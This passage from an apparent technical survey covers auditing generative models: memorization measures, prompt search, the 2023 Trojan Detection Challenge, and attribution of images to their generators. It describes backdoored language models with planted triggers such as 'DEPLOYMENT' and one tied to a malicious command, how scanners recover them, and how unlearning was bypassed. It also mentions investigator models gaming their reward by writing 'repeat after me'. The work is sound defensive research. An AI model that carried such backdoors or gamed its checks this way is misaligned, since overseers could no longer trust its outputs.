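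When the vector encoded the entire prompt, the model gave no readable answers on a test of general knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 63.2% to zero. With a random vector in the same place, accuracy was 62.7%. The zero is less surprising given that the search had optimized the vector to make the model repeat the prompt, not answer it. The drop on HellaSwag is harder to explain.

Tarasov and colleagues also blocked the vector's influence on one group of layers at a time. Blocking it in the first several layers brought the HellaSwag score back to normal and destroyed the reconstruction. They describe the vector as steering the model in a brittle way rather than encoding the meaning of the text. They did not test whether vectors for memorized texts do less damage.

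Different vectors can produce the same text. Kuratov and colleagues optimized vectors from different random starts and found that two vectors for the same text were hardly more alike than two vectors for different texts. Blending even two vectors for the same text introduced errors in every case they examined, whereas with faces in StyleGAN, a successful blend was a sign that the model had learned something about faces.

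The capacity of a vector depends strongly on the model's architecture. Tarasov and colleagues cut several models down to their first few layers, retrained them briefly to repair the damage, and repeated the search. Qwen3-8B reproduced 119 tokens with one layer, 180 with two, 304 with four and 625 with eight, compared with 774 for all 36 layers. Adding layers does not always increase capacity, since the largest SmolLM2 model did better with its first eight layers than with all 24. Capacity also depends on width, the number of values in each internal vector. Among three SmolLM2 models cut to eight layers each, the average rose from 42 tokens at a width of 576 to 429 at a width of 2,048. A difference in capacity between two models is weak evidence of what their developers trained them on.

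Another of their experiments resembles the test with an untrained network that exposed false positives in image models. They randomized the weights in all of SmolLM2-1.7B's transformer layers, which do nearly all of its processing, and kept only the trained vectors for the vocabulary and the output stage that uses them to score the next token. The learned input vector still produced 148 tokens of the chosen text on average, compared with 335 for the intact model. A network with random layers can't have kept the wording of a book, so those 148 tokens must have come from the vector. When they randomized the output stage instead, the average fell to 33. The search therefore depends on something learned in training, though apparently more on the vocabulary than on any text.

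### Measuring bits instead of success

Because a vector supplies a limited number of bits, a better sign of memorization would be that it works for much longer stretches of one text than of similar unseen texts. If a model had memorized a book well enough to give each token a probability of 0.9, a vector that supplies 4,866 bits could in principle produce about 32,000 tokens of it, instead of 1,568. The old books showed no such advantage over fan fiction, probably because the models had not memorized those passages well. A proper test of the method would include passages already known to be memorized, which Kuratov and colleagues did not use.

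But the auditor can get the same information without a vector, by computing how improbable the text is under the model. This takes a single pass and needs only the model's probabilities, whereas searching for a vector requires access to the model's internals. The number of search steps mostly seems to reflect the same improbability. Tarasov and colleagues compared the steps needed to add each token with how improbable that token was under the unaided model, and the rank correlation for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical order.

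A low bit count still needs a comparison with similar unseen text. Suppose a 50-token passage requires 8 bits, while unseen passages of the same length, genre and period require around 150. The gap of about 142 bits would be hard to explain unless the model had trained on the passage or on something that quotes it. A list of consecutive numbers might also require 8 bits, but so would an unseen list of the same kind, so there would be no gap.

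When matched texts are hard to find, a second model can serve as the reference:

excess = log₂ P(y in the audited model) − log₂ P(y in the reference model)

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) splits this difference into one term per token, which shows where in a passage the audited model has its advantage. It also warns that a positive total can come from exposure to the particular text, from a better grasp of language in general, or from both. A large modern model will beat a small old one on almost any text, so the best reference is a model of similar quality that has not seen the text. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) treats the idea more formally, measuring memorization by how much a trained model reduces the length of the shortest possible description of a text. It uses a reference model to separate unintended memorization from what the trained model was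 supposed to learn about the data in general. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so in practice researchers estimate it from the model's probabilities.

The probability a model assigns to a text without a prompt can also miss memorization that depends on a cue. A model may predict every sentence in a chapter almost with certainty once given the opening words, but be unlikely to produce those words unprompted. In that case, the text's low probability comes mostly from the first few tokens, which the auditor can see in the per-token probabilities. If the cue is something other than the start of the text, such as a title or an odd phrase, the auditor has to find it. A short prompt of real words can supply such a cue while being too short to contain the whole chapter.

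## Searching for short prompts that reveal memorized text or hidden behaviour

Restricting a search to real tokens, rather than learned input vectors, removes nearly all of the prompt's capacity to store the target text. Five tokens from Llama 3.1's vocabulary hold at most 85 bits, about as much as ten characters of plain text. If five tokens make the model produce a whole paragraph, most of that paragraph must have come from the model rather than the prompt.

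The restriction also makes the search much harder. A program can change the numbers in a vector slightly and check whether the match improves, but it can only replace one token with another. Pythia, a family of open models, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and therefore about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token prompts. Trying them all at a million per second would take about ten billion years. Practical searches instead use the gradient to guess which token swaps might help, run the model on a sample of those swaps, and keep the best one. The guesses are often wrong because the gradient describes small changes and a swap is a large one, so these searches can easily miss a prompt that exists.

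### The adversarial compression ratio

Schwarzschild and colleagues use the length of the shortest working prompt to measure memorization. For a model M and a target text y, the adversarial compression ratio is

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

where x* is the shortest prompt for which M's greedy output is exactly y, and |·| counts tokens. They call y memorized if the ratio exceeds a threshold, which is 1 in their experiments. The definition applies only to texts from the training data, so a high ratio is not meant to prove membership.

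Nobody can check every prompt, so their program, MiniPrompt, searches one length at a time. Suppose that y is a quotation of 25 tokens. The program starts with five random tokens and makes up to 200 rounds of swaps. Say it finds a prompt that produces the quotation. It then starts again with four random tokens and succeeds, but with three it fails. After a failure it would normally try five tokens more, but eight is longer than the prompt it already has, so it stops there:

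ACR = 25 / 4 = 6.25

If the first attempt had failed, the program would have moved up to ten tokens, allowed more rounds, and worked down from there.

Llama-2-7B-chat reproduced a well-known saying about imperfection, madness and genius word for word when the user's message was "Give me a famous quote" followed by "Iron imper", two tokens found by the search. The second token is the start of the saying's first word, so the search had found a cue. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe the saying as compressed to two tokens, although the request before them surely also helped to elicit it.

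They tested the ratio on four kinds of text, using Pythia-1.4B:

- Of the famous quotations, 47% had a ratio above 1, and the average was 1.17.
- Some sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data had a ratio above 1. Their average lay between those of the quotations and the news.
- No sentence from Associated Press news published in November 2023, after the model's training, had a ratio above 1.
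- None of 100 random token sequences did either.

Larger Pythia models memorized more of the quotations.

We learn nothing about the model from the result for random sequences, because it was practically certain in advance. There are so few shorter prompts that at most about one random sequence in 50,000 can have one that produces it. The news sentences are the useful control, because Pythia had learned a great deal about how such sentences are written, and the search still never found a prompt shorter than the sentence.

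Schwarzschild and colleagues also had ChatGPT reword 100 quotations. The average ratio fell to 0.68 and the share above 1 to 11%, which they take as evidence that the ratio measures storage of the exact wording. That seems mostly right, but the 11% deserves attention too. Pythia had presumably not seen most of these rewordings, so 11% may be close to the false-positive rate for text of this kind. It is much less reassuring than the zero for news. (A reworded quotation keeps many of the original's words, so memory of the original may have helped.)

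### Texts that a model was supposed to forget

The easiest way for a developer to hide memorized text is to tell the model not to produce it. When the researchers added an instruction not to produce famous quotations, Llama-2-7B-chat refused to give one even when prompted with the two tokens that had worked before. A new search found a different prompt, about as short, that produced the quotation again. Over five quotations, the paper reports an average compression ratio of 6.54 with the instruction and 4.74 without it. These labels are probably swapped, because the paper also says that the instruction made compression slightly harder, which would lower the ratio. The instruction doesn't change the weights, so the quotations were still in the model, and a good test of memorization should detect them.

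They then trained Phi-1.5, a small language model, on TOFU's 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and used gradient ascent to make it forget 5% of them. After 16 steps, the model no longer answered any of the forgotten questions in the original words. Asked about one author's parents, for example, it gave the wrong professions. A considerable share of the answers still had a ratio above 1, which suggests that the model had kept them, but there is no baseline showing what share would do so in a Phi-1.5 never trained on TOFU. When the prompts were learned input vectors, models that had never seen TOFU did as well as those that had. Short prompts of real tokens should distinguish the two kinds of model better, but only that baseline could confirm this.

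Another test used a version of Llama 2 whose developers had tried to make it forget Harry Potter. Nearly as much Harry Potter text was compressible afterward as before. I would trust the researchers' other evidence here more than the ratio, if only because it came from such plain prompts.

 

The model answered correctly when asked the same questions in Russian. It also still assigned higher probability to correct answers than to wrong ones. Prompts designed only to make the model answer affirmatively elicited 57% of the Harry Potter responses before the unlearning and 50% after it. None of these prompts contained the answers, so the model must have supplied them.

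### What a ratio above 1 is worth

The search gives only a lower bound on the ratio, so any error makes the text look less memorized than it is. If a three-token prompt for the 25-token quotation exists and the program missed it, the true ratio is 8.3 rather than 6.25. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the tests with a search that uses random swaps instead of the gradient. It found slightly longer prompts, but the four kinds of text ranked in the same order, so the ranking doesn't depend on the gradient. We don't know how far either search falls short of the best prompt. A better search would also raise the ratios of unseen text, so an auditor who adopts one has to run the controls again.

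The ratio of passage tokens to prompt tokens can overstate compression, because a prompt token can hold more bits than the model needs for a token of prose. A token from Pythia's vocabulary can carry 15.6 bits, so the four-token prompt holds at most 62. The experiments with learned vectors imply that Pythia-1.4B needs about 5 bits per token for prose from old books, or 125 bits for a 25-token passage. The four-token prompt could therefore have supplied only half of what an unfamiliar passage requires. But a 24-token prompt can hold 374 bits, three times what the passage needs, and its ratio would still be above 1. A prompt holds too few bits for such a passage only when the ratio is above about 3.

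In practice, the search never reached a ratio above 1 for an unseen news sentence, so Pythia evidently uses the information in a prompt very inefficiently. A threshold of 1 is workable for that reason, but the result comes from one family of models and one search. A model that followed odd prompts more precisely might need a higher threshold.

Schwarzschild and colleagues prefer tokens because a judge or jury can understand them. They also point out that a developer can change any probability-based measure by rescaling the model's probabilities, without altering its greedy output. They leave the threshold open and suggest it could depend on the text. For example, a text might count as memorized only if the model compresses it better than SMAZ, a program for compressing short strings of English. Many fewer of their samples pass that test.

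Such a threshold helps with ordinary predictable prose but not with "count from 1 to 1000", the prompt they set aside as a gray area. SMAZ has no rule for counting, so the model would easily compress the numbers more than SMAZ does. A second language model would be a better reference because it would also predict the numbers easily.

A harder case is one of the Wikipedia sentences that compressed: "The Burton is a historic apartment building located at Indianapolis, Indiana." Schwarzschild and colleagues group it with strings that appear many times on the internet. But the sentence follows a formula, and a prompt that conveyed only the name, the city and the type of building might produce it. An auditor could test this by running the same search on a sentence about an invented building in another city. If that compressed equally well, the model would have memorized the formula, but not necessarily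 the sentence.

### Prompting with a text's own opening

Most research on extracting memorized text does not search for prompts. The researcher gives the model the opening of a training text and checks whether the model reproduces what follows. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) reports that the usual test uses an opening of 50 tokens and a continuation of 50. The survey calls text that passes this test "discoverable" and uses "extractable" only for text that someone without access to the training data can make the model produce.

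Measured memorization rates depend heavily on the method. Early researchers confirmed by hand that GPT-2 had memorized about 0.00001% of its training data, a figure limited by how much they could check. Later researchers prompted Pythia and other open models with millions of five-token pieces of Wikipedia and found that 0.1% to 1% of the outputs were memorized. In one study that Satvaty and colleagues describe, counting near matches as well as exact ones could double the measured memorization.

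A 50-token opening that yields a 50-token continuation has a compression ratio of 1, which would not count as memorized. Yet it can be better evidence of memorization than a 40-token prompt found by search. The researcher fixes the opening without looking at the continuation, so nobody can have tuned it to encode the answer, whereas a search uses the answer to choose among 50,000⁴⁰ possible prompts. An opening does reveal the subject and style, but a comparison with new texts, like the one Cooper and colleagues made with Wikipedia entries, can show how much that helps the model predict the continuation.

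When a model has strongly memorized a text, as Llama 3.1 70B has with the first Harry Potter book, an auditor may only need to prompt it with the opening. Searching for a prompt is more useful when the developer has instructed or retrained the model not to continue the text, since even a small change of this kind can stop a completion test from revealing text that is still in the weights.

### Auditing as an optimization problem

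Searches over real tokens can also look for behavior that an auditor suspects but has never seen. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, gave an early general statement of the idea. The auditor writes a score φ(x, o) that is high when a prompt x and an output o together show the behavior, such as a French prompt with an English output. The problem is then to

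maximize φ(x, o), subject to o being the model's greedy output for x

Their algorithm, ARCA, replaces the condition with a reward for making o probable given x:

maximize φ(x, o) + λ · log P(o | x)

It changes one token at a time, in the prompt or the output. If P(o | x) is above one half, greedy decoding always produces o, and much lower probabilities are often enough in practice.

Jones and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models. In one experiment, they searched for prompts that would produce the name of each of the 100 US senators. To rule out copying, the prompt could not share any token with the name. ARCA succeeded in 72% of its searches on GPT-2 across several prompt lengths. The prompts it found included "Florida governor", which led to Rick Scott, who had once held that office, and "Russia USPS chairman", which led to Ed Markey.

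They class the first as an outdated fact and the second as a factual error, but only the first is very informative about GPT-2. A user might well type "Florida governor". The office of "Russia USPS chairman" doesn't exist, and the search chose those words because they led to Markey. Three GPT-2 tokens can carry 47 bits, and specifying a two-token name takes at most 31, so the prompt could encode any such name. The rule against shared tokens prevents the prompt from copying the name, but not from encoding it in other tokens.

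Failed searches are also hard to interpret. For toxic comments three tokens long, every method failed more often than it succeeded. Some of these comments may have no prompt that produces them. Among comments for which at least one search worked, ARCA's success rate on GPT-2 was 58%, so it often missed prompts that existed. Jones and colleagues list certifying that a model lacks a failure among the problems they leave unsolved.

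They also searched for any harmless prompt with a toxic output, without specifying the output. When they used a neural network to score toxicity, the search found text that the network scored wrongly, so they switched to a cruder score that adds up the toxicity of individual tokens. Any audit that optimizes against an automatic scorer runs this risk, so someone has to read the results.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

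Auditing is easier to evaluate when someone already knows the right answer. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) describes the aim of the Trojan Detection Challenge as better detection of hidden functionality in language models. Contestants were asked to recover triggers that the organizers had planted.

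The organizers trained two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, to produce 100 target strings, each in response to ten different triggers. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", and its target was a malicious system command. Contestants received all 100 targets, the triggers for 20 of them and the original Pythia models, and had to find the remaining 800 triggers.

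Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores. Both use BLEU, which rates the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. The success score compares the model's output with the target. Recall takes each planted trigger, finds the submitted prompt most similar to it and averages these similarities:

recall = average over planted triggers t of [ max over submitted prompts x of BLEU(x, t) ]

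These are their results for the smaller model. GCG is the search that MiniPrompt uses, and the first three rows are the baseline methods:

| Method | Success | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| UAT | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.987 | 0.167 |

The winning team made the model produce nearly every target, but its recall of 0.167 is close to chance. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score 0.14 to 0.17, because short texts share some words by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the random baseline at 0.14, only 0.027 below the best entries, and questions whether such searches are suitable for reliable auditing.

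The winners, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), agree in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that no contestant identified the planted triggers. The winners had produced every target on their own computers, and they attribute their slightly lower official score to rounding differences.

They also found a reason for the low recall by starting searches from the planted triggers themselves. In the final version of the smaller model, the search stayed at only about 33% of the triggers, and in the practice-phase version at 5.5%. From the others, it moved to a nearby prompt that made the target more probable. A search that maximizes the target's probability will therefore tend to leave a planted trigger even if it reaches one.

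So a working prompt is not evidence that anyone planted a trigger. The obvious control was to run the same search on the original Pythia. If that model produced the malicious commands about as often, the 98.7% would reflect the power of the search. Maloyan and colleagues give no figure for the original model.

When Straznickas and colleagues started a search from a known trigger for an unrelated target, it often finished far sooner than from random tokens or ordinary text, sometimes within one to three rounds. This hints at something specific to the altered models, and they suspect that training had linked the planted triggers inside the model. As with memorized pictures, the speed of a search may be more informative than whether it succeeds, although an auditor would need to know one trigger already to use this.

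Contestants had advantages that a real auditor would lack, most importantly the list of targets. Both accounts mention theoretical work suggesting that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an expert could plant a backdoor that no efficient search can find. Maloyan and colleagues note that researchers have shown this only for toy models.

### Reconstructing triggers from what the model leaks

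In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft observed that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. Their scanner uses this to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it generate what comes next, repeating this with 510 sampling settings. In 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the leaked text was more similar to training examples containing the trigger than to ordinary ones.

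The scanner then collects fragments that recur in the leaked text and puts each in front of ordinary prompts. It looks for three effects:

- The rest of the prompt draws little on the fragment in the model's attention layers, as if the model processed the two separately.
- The output becomes less varied.
- The output differs sharply from what the model produces without the fragment.

The scanner searches without being given the trigger or the hidden behavior, so it can't tune a prompt to produce that behavior. This makes its successes easier to interpret than those in the Trojan Detection Challenge.

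*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the scanner's results. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few clean models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code. The paper warns that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, or backdoors in models trained not to react to inexact versions of the trigger.

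Many backdoors are imprecise, so prompts that don't exactly match the trigger can still activate them. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, a sequence of five tokens. In the smallest model, a single one of these tokens set off the behavior about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger worked. This imprecision helps auditors detect backdoors, since a partial trigger is enough. It also makes the results of the Trojan Detection Challenge harder to interpret, because some of the prompts that looked nothing like the triggers may still have worked through the backdoor.

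Other methods find text related to a trigger without eliciting the hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama 2 model with the same "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. Its method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first, but none of them produced the hidden output. For another model, whose trigger came from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An investigator could learn a good deal from such clues, but they don't prove by themselves that a model has a backdoor.

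Triggers can also be facts instead of strings, for example that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known hidden action to a trigger of this kind. They found changes to the model's internal activity that caused the action, then compared these changes with features they could interpret. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

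### Investigator models

Searching from scratch for each target output is slow and tends to return gibberish prompts. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, instead trained a language model to propose prompts. They ran the target model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a million pieces of web text and recorded its continuations. They then trained a second copy of the model to predict each prompt from its continuation, and trained it further by rewarding prompts that made the desired output more probable.

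When trained only to maximize that reward, some investigators learned mainly to write "repeat after me" followed by the target, so the model only had to copy text from its prompt. Li and colleagues discouraged this by running several rounds, each of which penalized the kinds of prompts that earlier rounds had found. Later investigators led up to the target with a table of facts or with text that the target would naturally continue. These more varied prompts aren't necessarily fair evidence of what the model learned, because a table of facts can also supply the answer.

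The investigators also searched for prompts that elicit false statements. The targets were 3,600 wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions, and a verifier judged whether each response supported the wrong answer. With 25 attempts per target, the investigators succeeded in 85% of cases. In a similar test with 3,804 descriptions of disordered behavior from a psychiatric manual, they succeeded in 81%. The verifier was the same model as the one being tested, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is a weak judge of its own errors.

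Two of the published examples succeeded in different ways. One target was the belief that red capes anger bulls. The investigator asked which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, and the model replied that the cape's movement and color stimulate the animal to charge. The prompt mentioned neither capes nor red, so the misconception came from the model. The other target was the belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a dramatic monologue by someone who had just been bitten and was changing, and the model continued the story, adding an enzyme in the vampire's saliva. Because the prompt had supplied the belief, the reply shows at most that the model will continue a story based on it.

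### Revealing an ability or supplying it

A prompt reveals an ability if it only brings into use what the model already had, and supplies the ability if it contains the decisive information. Most cases fall somewhere in between, because even a good cue contains some information.

In extreme cases, counting bits can show that a prompt is too short to contain the information it elicits. Suppose that a model answers 200 multiple-choice questions at random, and a fixed prompt of ten tokens makes it answer all of them correctly. With four options each, the answers amount to 400 bits, while ten tokens of Llama's vocabulary carry at most 170, so the prompt can't have contained the answers. Counting bits can't rule this out for a single name or a short command, because ten tokens can encode either.

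Those cases need the usual controls, including a target the model can't have learned and a comparison model. The target might be an invented quotation, a false claim that nobody believes, or a malicious command that no one planted. The comparison model could be the version from before the suspected training, which developers and contestants often have but outside auditors may not.

It also helps to choose prompts without looking at the answer. Examples are a translated question, a text's own opening and the leaked fragments in Microsoft's scanner.

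When a search does need the answer, the auditor can withhold part of it. To test for a memorized speech, one could search for a prompt that produces the first 25 tokens and then let the model continue. If the model recites the next 200, the search can't have put them into the prompt, because it didn't use them. Running the same test on similar speeches from after the model's training would show how much of the text the model could guess. For a hidden skill, the auditor would search on some problems and test the prompt on others, much as a learned vector that generates many different churches is better evidence than a latent that reproduces one. Likewise, a prompt for a planted backdoor should trigger the behavior when placed before requests that weren't used in the search, and should fail to do so in the original model.

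## Tracing an image to its generator and a model to its training data

Origin attribution is the task of finding which model made an image. Inversion suits this task better than it suits testing for memorization or erased concepts, because the model that made an image must have an input that produces it. The auditor can also test the search for such an input on new images from the model, as Bau and colleagues did. If the search nearly always succeeds on those, a failure on the disputed image is good evidence that something else made that image, as long as nobody has edited it since.

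A successful reconstruction is harder to interpret than a failed one, because a model can also reproduce images it didn't make. The auditor needs to know how closely the model reproduces images from other sources. This can usually be tested, since photographs and images from other generators are plentiful.

### Choosing among known generators

The simplest rule comes from Albright and McCloskey (2019), in *Source Generator Attribution via Inversion*. They invert the image with every candidate generator and pick the one with the lowest reconstruction error. For generator j, the error is

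L_j = min over z of ‖I − G_j(z)‖² / n

where I is the image and n is the number of values in it. With two candidates, they express their confidence as

S = (L₂ − L₁) / (L₂ + L₁)

A score near 1 points to generator 1, a score near −1 points to generator 2, and a score near 0 is inconclusive. Errors of 0.001 and 0.009, for example, give a score of 0.8.

The rule relies on the small size of a GAN's input. With so few numbers to vary, a generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images. Two generators start from different random weights and usually train on their pictures in a different order, so they are very unlikely to produce the same set of images.

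Different generators can still produce similar images. Albright and McCloskey trained pairs of small generators on handwritten digits. In the first pair, one generator was trained only on even digits and the other only on odd digits. The rule identified the source almost perfectly, even though the even-digit generator made a good copy of a 9, a digit absent from its training data. An auditor who tried only that generator might have credited it with the 9. Attribution was harder when both generators were trained on the same digits, but even when only their initial random weights differed, the rule attributed over 70% of the digits with very high confidence.

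On 1,500 faces generated by three GANs, the rule was right for every image from two of them and for 95% of the images from the third, ProGAN. In the failures that Albright and McCloskey show, even the best reconstruction was poor, so the search had plainly gone wrong.

This rule always attributes the image to one of the candidates, even if it is a photograph that no generator made. *Single-Model Attribution of Generative Models Through Final-Layer Inversion* (Laszkiewicz, Ricker and colleagues, 2023) calls this the closed-world setting, in which the auditor knows every possible source in advance. But new generators keep appearing, so an auditor often needs to test a single model and be able to conclude that something else made the image.

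### Testing a single generator

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Alteration-free and Model-agnostic Origin Attribution of Generated Images*, do this with a threshold on the reconstruction error. They justify their method, RONAN, with a theorem. If a model is deterministic and the search always finds the best input, then every image the model can produce has a lower error than every image it can't. This follows because the error is zero for an image the model can produce and above zero for any other.

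No real search is perfect, as the paper acknowledges. Many models also add random noise while generating, and the paper counts this noise as part of the input. The theorem remains true but can become uninformative, because a larger input reaches more images. A normalizing flow can produce every image, so the theorem cannot separate its images from others. A diffusion model comes close to this, since with very small steps every array has a starting latent. The theorem also concerns what a model *can* produce, whereas the auditor wants to know what it *did* produce.

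RONAN therefore bases its limit on measured errors. It generates 100 images with the model, inverts them and records the mean and standard deviation of their errors. It then inverts the disputed image and attributes it to the model if its error is within the limit, which is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean with the default settings.

Simple pictures are easier to reconstruct, so RONAN first divides each error by the error of a reference model trained on other data:

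calibrated error = error with the model under test / error with the reference model

On Stable Diffusion 2.0, this raised accuracy from 75% to 87.5%, although the test used only 20 generated pictures of Shiba dogs and 20 from the internet.

The program calculates its error limit only from the model's own images, so the limit controls how often the test misses those images. The rate at which the test wrongly attributes other images to the model depends on which other images are tested, and the auditor has to measure it separately. The paper nevertheless describes a low error as rejecting, at a significance level of 5%, the hypothesis that the image came from elsewhere.

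Across several kinds of model, RONAN recognized 95.7% of the models' own images, with a false-positive rate of about 5%. It was 93.0% accurate at distinguishing a model's images from those of a model with the same architecture but different training data. When one GAN had trained on all of CIFAR-10 and another on a random 90% of it, RONAN separated their images with 96.5% accuracy.

RONAN also distinguished the models' images from their training pictures with an average accuracy of 94.2%, compared with 95.9% for unseen pictures. A model usually cannot reproduce its training pictures closely, so testing whether it generated an image is a poor way to tell whether it trained on that image. A partial exception was a consistency model, a fast relative of diffusion models, trained on ImageNet. RONAN wrongly attributed 24 of 100 training photographs to it, and 11 of 100 unseen ones. The model may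 reproduce photographs it trained on a little more easily, but the samples are small.

### Inverting only the decoder

RONAN did badly on a larger test with Stable Diffusion and similar models. In *How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?*, Wang, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) found that its accuracy was between 49% and 56%, where guessing would give 50%. RONAN attributed nearly every image to whichever model they were testing.

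Inverting such a model in full is difficult because the auditor doesn't know the prompt, the sampler or the number of steps. Their own method, LatentTracer, needs none of these because it inverts only the VAE's decoder, the last stage of generation. It searches for the compressed array that the decoder turns into the disputed image. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 this array is only about 2% of the image's size, so the decoder can't produce most images, and the theorem can be used to separate those it can produce from those it can't.

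The search starts from the encoder's estimate of the array and improves it by gradient descent. Both parts were needed because the encoder's estimate is only approximate, and descent from a random start left the two groups of errors overlapping. Combining them cut the search from 400 steps to 100, and the time per image on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 88 seconds to about 22.

LatentTracer recognized about 95% to 97% of each model's own images. The table shows how many of 500 images from each other source it wrongly attributed to the model under test:

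| Model under test | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 base | Stable Diffusion XL | Kandinsky 2.1 | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | – | 53 | 81 | 65 | 10 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 base | 0 | – | 53 | 1 | 6 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 12 | 46 | 82 | – | 0 |

The average accuracy was 93.4% against other models and 97.9% against real photographs, but error rates varied widely between pairs of models. LatentTracer never attributed an image from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to version 2, but it attributed more than a tenth of version 2's images to version 1.4. An auditor therefore can't apply the false-positive rate from one pair of models to another. LatentTracer also omits RONAN's correction for complexity, and its developers suspect that very bright or intricate images cause some of its errors.

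Even LatentTracer's low false positive rate on photographs matters when most of the images it checks are real. Suppose a photography contest receives 1,000 entries, 10 of which were generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. LatentTracer would flag about 10 of the generated images and about 20 of the 990 photographs, so about two thirds of the flagged entries would be real photographs.

### Related models and laundered photographs

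Since LatentTracer examines only the decoder, it can't distinguish models that share one. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 have the same VAE, and the researchers left such pairs out of their tests. The same problem arises when someone fine-tunes a model (trains it further on their own pictures) and leaves the VAE unchanged. LatentTracer should attribute the fine-tuned model's images to the original as readily as the original's own. A positive result therefore identifies a group of models with the same decoder, and a company that suspects someone of using its stolen model would need other evidence if the VAE is public.

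An attribution by LatentTracer may not even show that a diffusion model was involved. In one experiment, researchers passed real photographs through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion's VAE, and LatentTracer distinguished them from untouched photographs with 98.2% accuracy. So if a photographer's picture goes through this VAE for any reason, LatentTracer will probably attribute it to Stable Diffusion. Someone could do this deliberately to discredit a genuine photograph.

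Inverting even less of the model makes the search easier still. Laszkiewicz and colleagues invert only the final layer, in a method called FLIPAD. In one of their GANs, this layer turns 262,144 numbers into an image of 12,288, so every image has infinitely many possible inputs and the reconstruction error carries no information. FLIPAD looks at the recovered input instead. It chooses the one that minimizes

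‖G_L(z) − o‖² + λ · ‖z − z̄‖₁

where G_L is the final layer, o is the image before the last fixed adjustment of its values, and z̄ is the average input that this layer receives in ordinary use. The second term adds up the absolute differences from that average, which favors an input that matches it in most places. This problem has a single best solution (with probability 1, under mild conditions), so the program needs no restarts. A separate network, trained on the model's images and on some others, then judges whether the recovered input looks normal for the model.

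On small GANs, FLIPAD averaged over 97.5% accuracy. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it separated the model's images from those of four other versions with 91% to 93% accuracy. But the same network scored 89% to 93% on raw pixels without inversion, so inversion contributed very little there. In a direct comparison on Stable Diffusion 2 base, Wang and colleagues measured 91% to 93% for FLIPAD and about 98% for LatentTracer.

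Other forensic methods look for traces directly in the pixels, and they also have trouble with related models. *Synthetic Image Verification in the Era of Generative AI* (Tariang, Corvi and colleagues, 2024) describes applying a noise filter to many images from one generator and averaging what the filter removes, which reveals a faint pattern typical of that generator. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney v5 have very similar patterns, while the patterns of DALL·E Mini, DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 differ greatly from one another.

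### Edited images and newer generators

Even a slight edit moves an image away from what the model can produce exactly, which raises its error toward that of other images. These are LatentTracer's accuracies for Stable Diffusion 2 base against version 1.5, one of its easiest pairs:

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| JPEG compression, quality 95 | 96.5% |
| JPEG compression, quality 70 | 90.8% |
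| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 89.3% |
| Contrast raised by half | 79.8% |
| Random noise, 5% of the pixel range | 80.7% |
| Strong blur | 78.4% |

FLIPAD is more fragile, even when trained on images with the same kind of damage. With small GANs trained on bedroom images, its average accuracy was 67.7% at JPEG quality 80 and 53.2% under heavier noise, though it handled blur well.

Images posted online often go through several such changes. Tariang and colleagues imitated this by cropping, resizing and compressing images, and the accuracy of some synthetic-image detectors fell almost to chance. Wang and colleagues list cropping among their edits but give no result for it. Cropping could be a serious problem for LatentTracer, because each position in the compressed array corresponds to a block of 8 × 8 pixels, and a crop can shift the picture relative to those blocks.

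None of these experiments includes a generator released after 2023, so the accuracies may not hold for the models in use in 2026. All the inversion methods need the model's weights, so only the developer can run them on a closed model, and the developer may have a stake in the result.

### Tests for membership

To find out whether a picture was in the training set, an auditor needs a different kind of test. Most membership tests for diffusion models don't search for an input. They measure how well the network handles the picture, on the theory that it should handle pictures from its training better than others. Rao and colleagues compare four such tests, each of which treats a low score as a sign of membership:

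- The loss test adds random noise to the picture and measures the error in the network's prediction of that noise.
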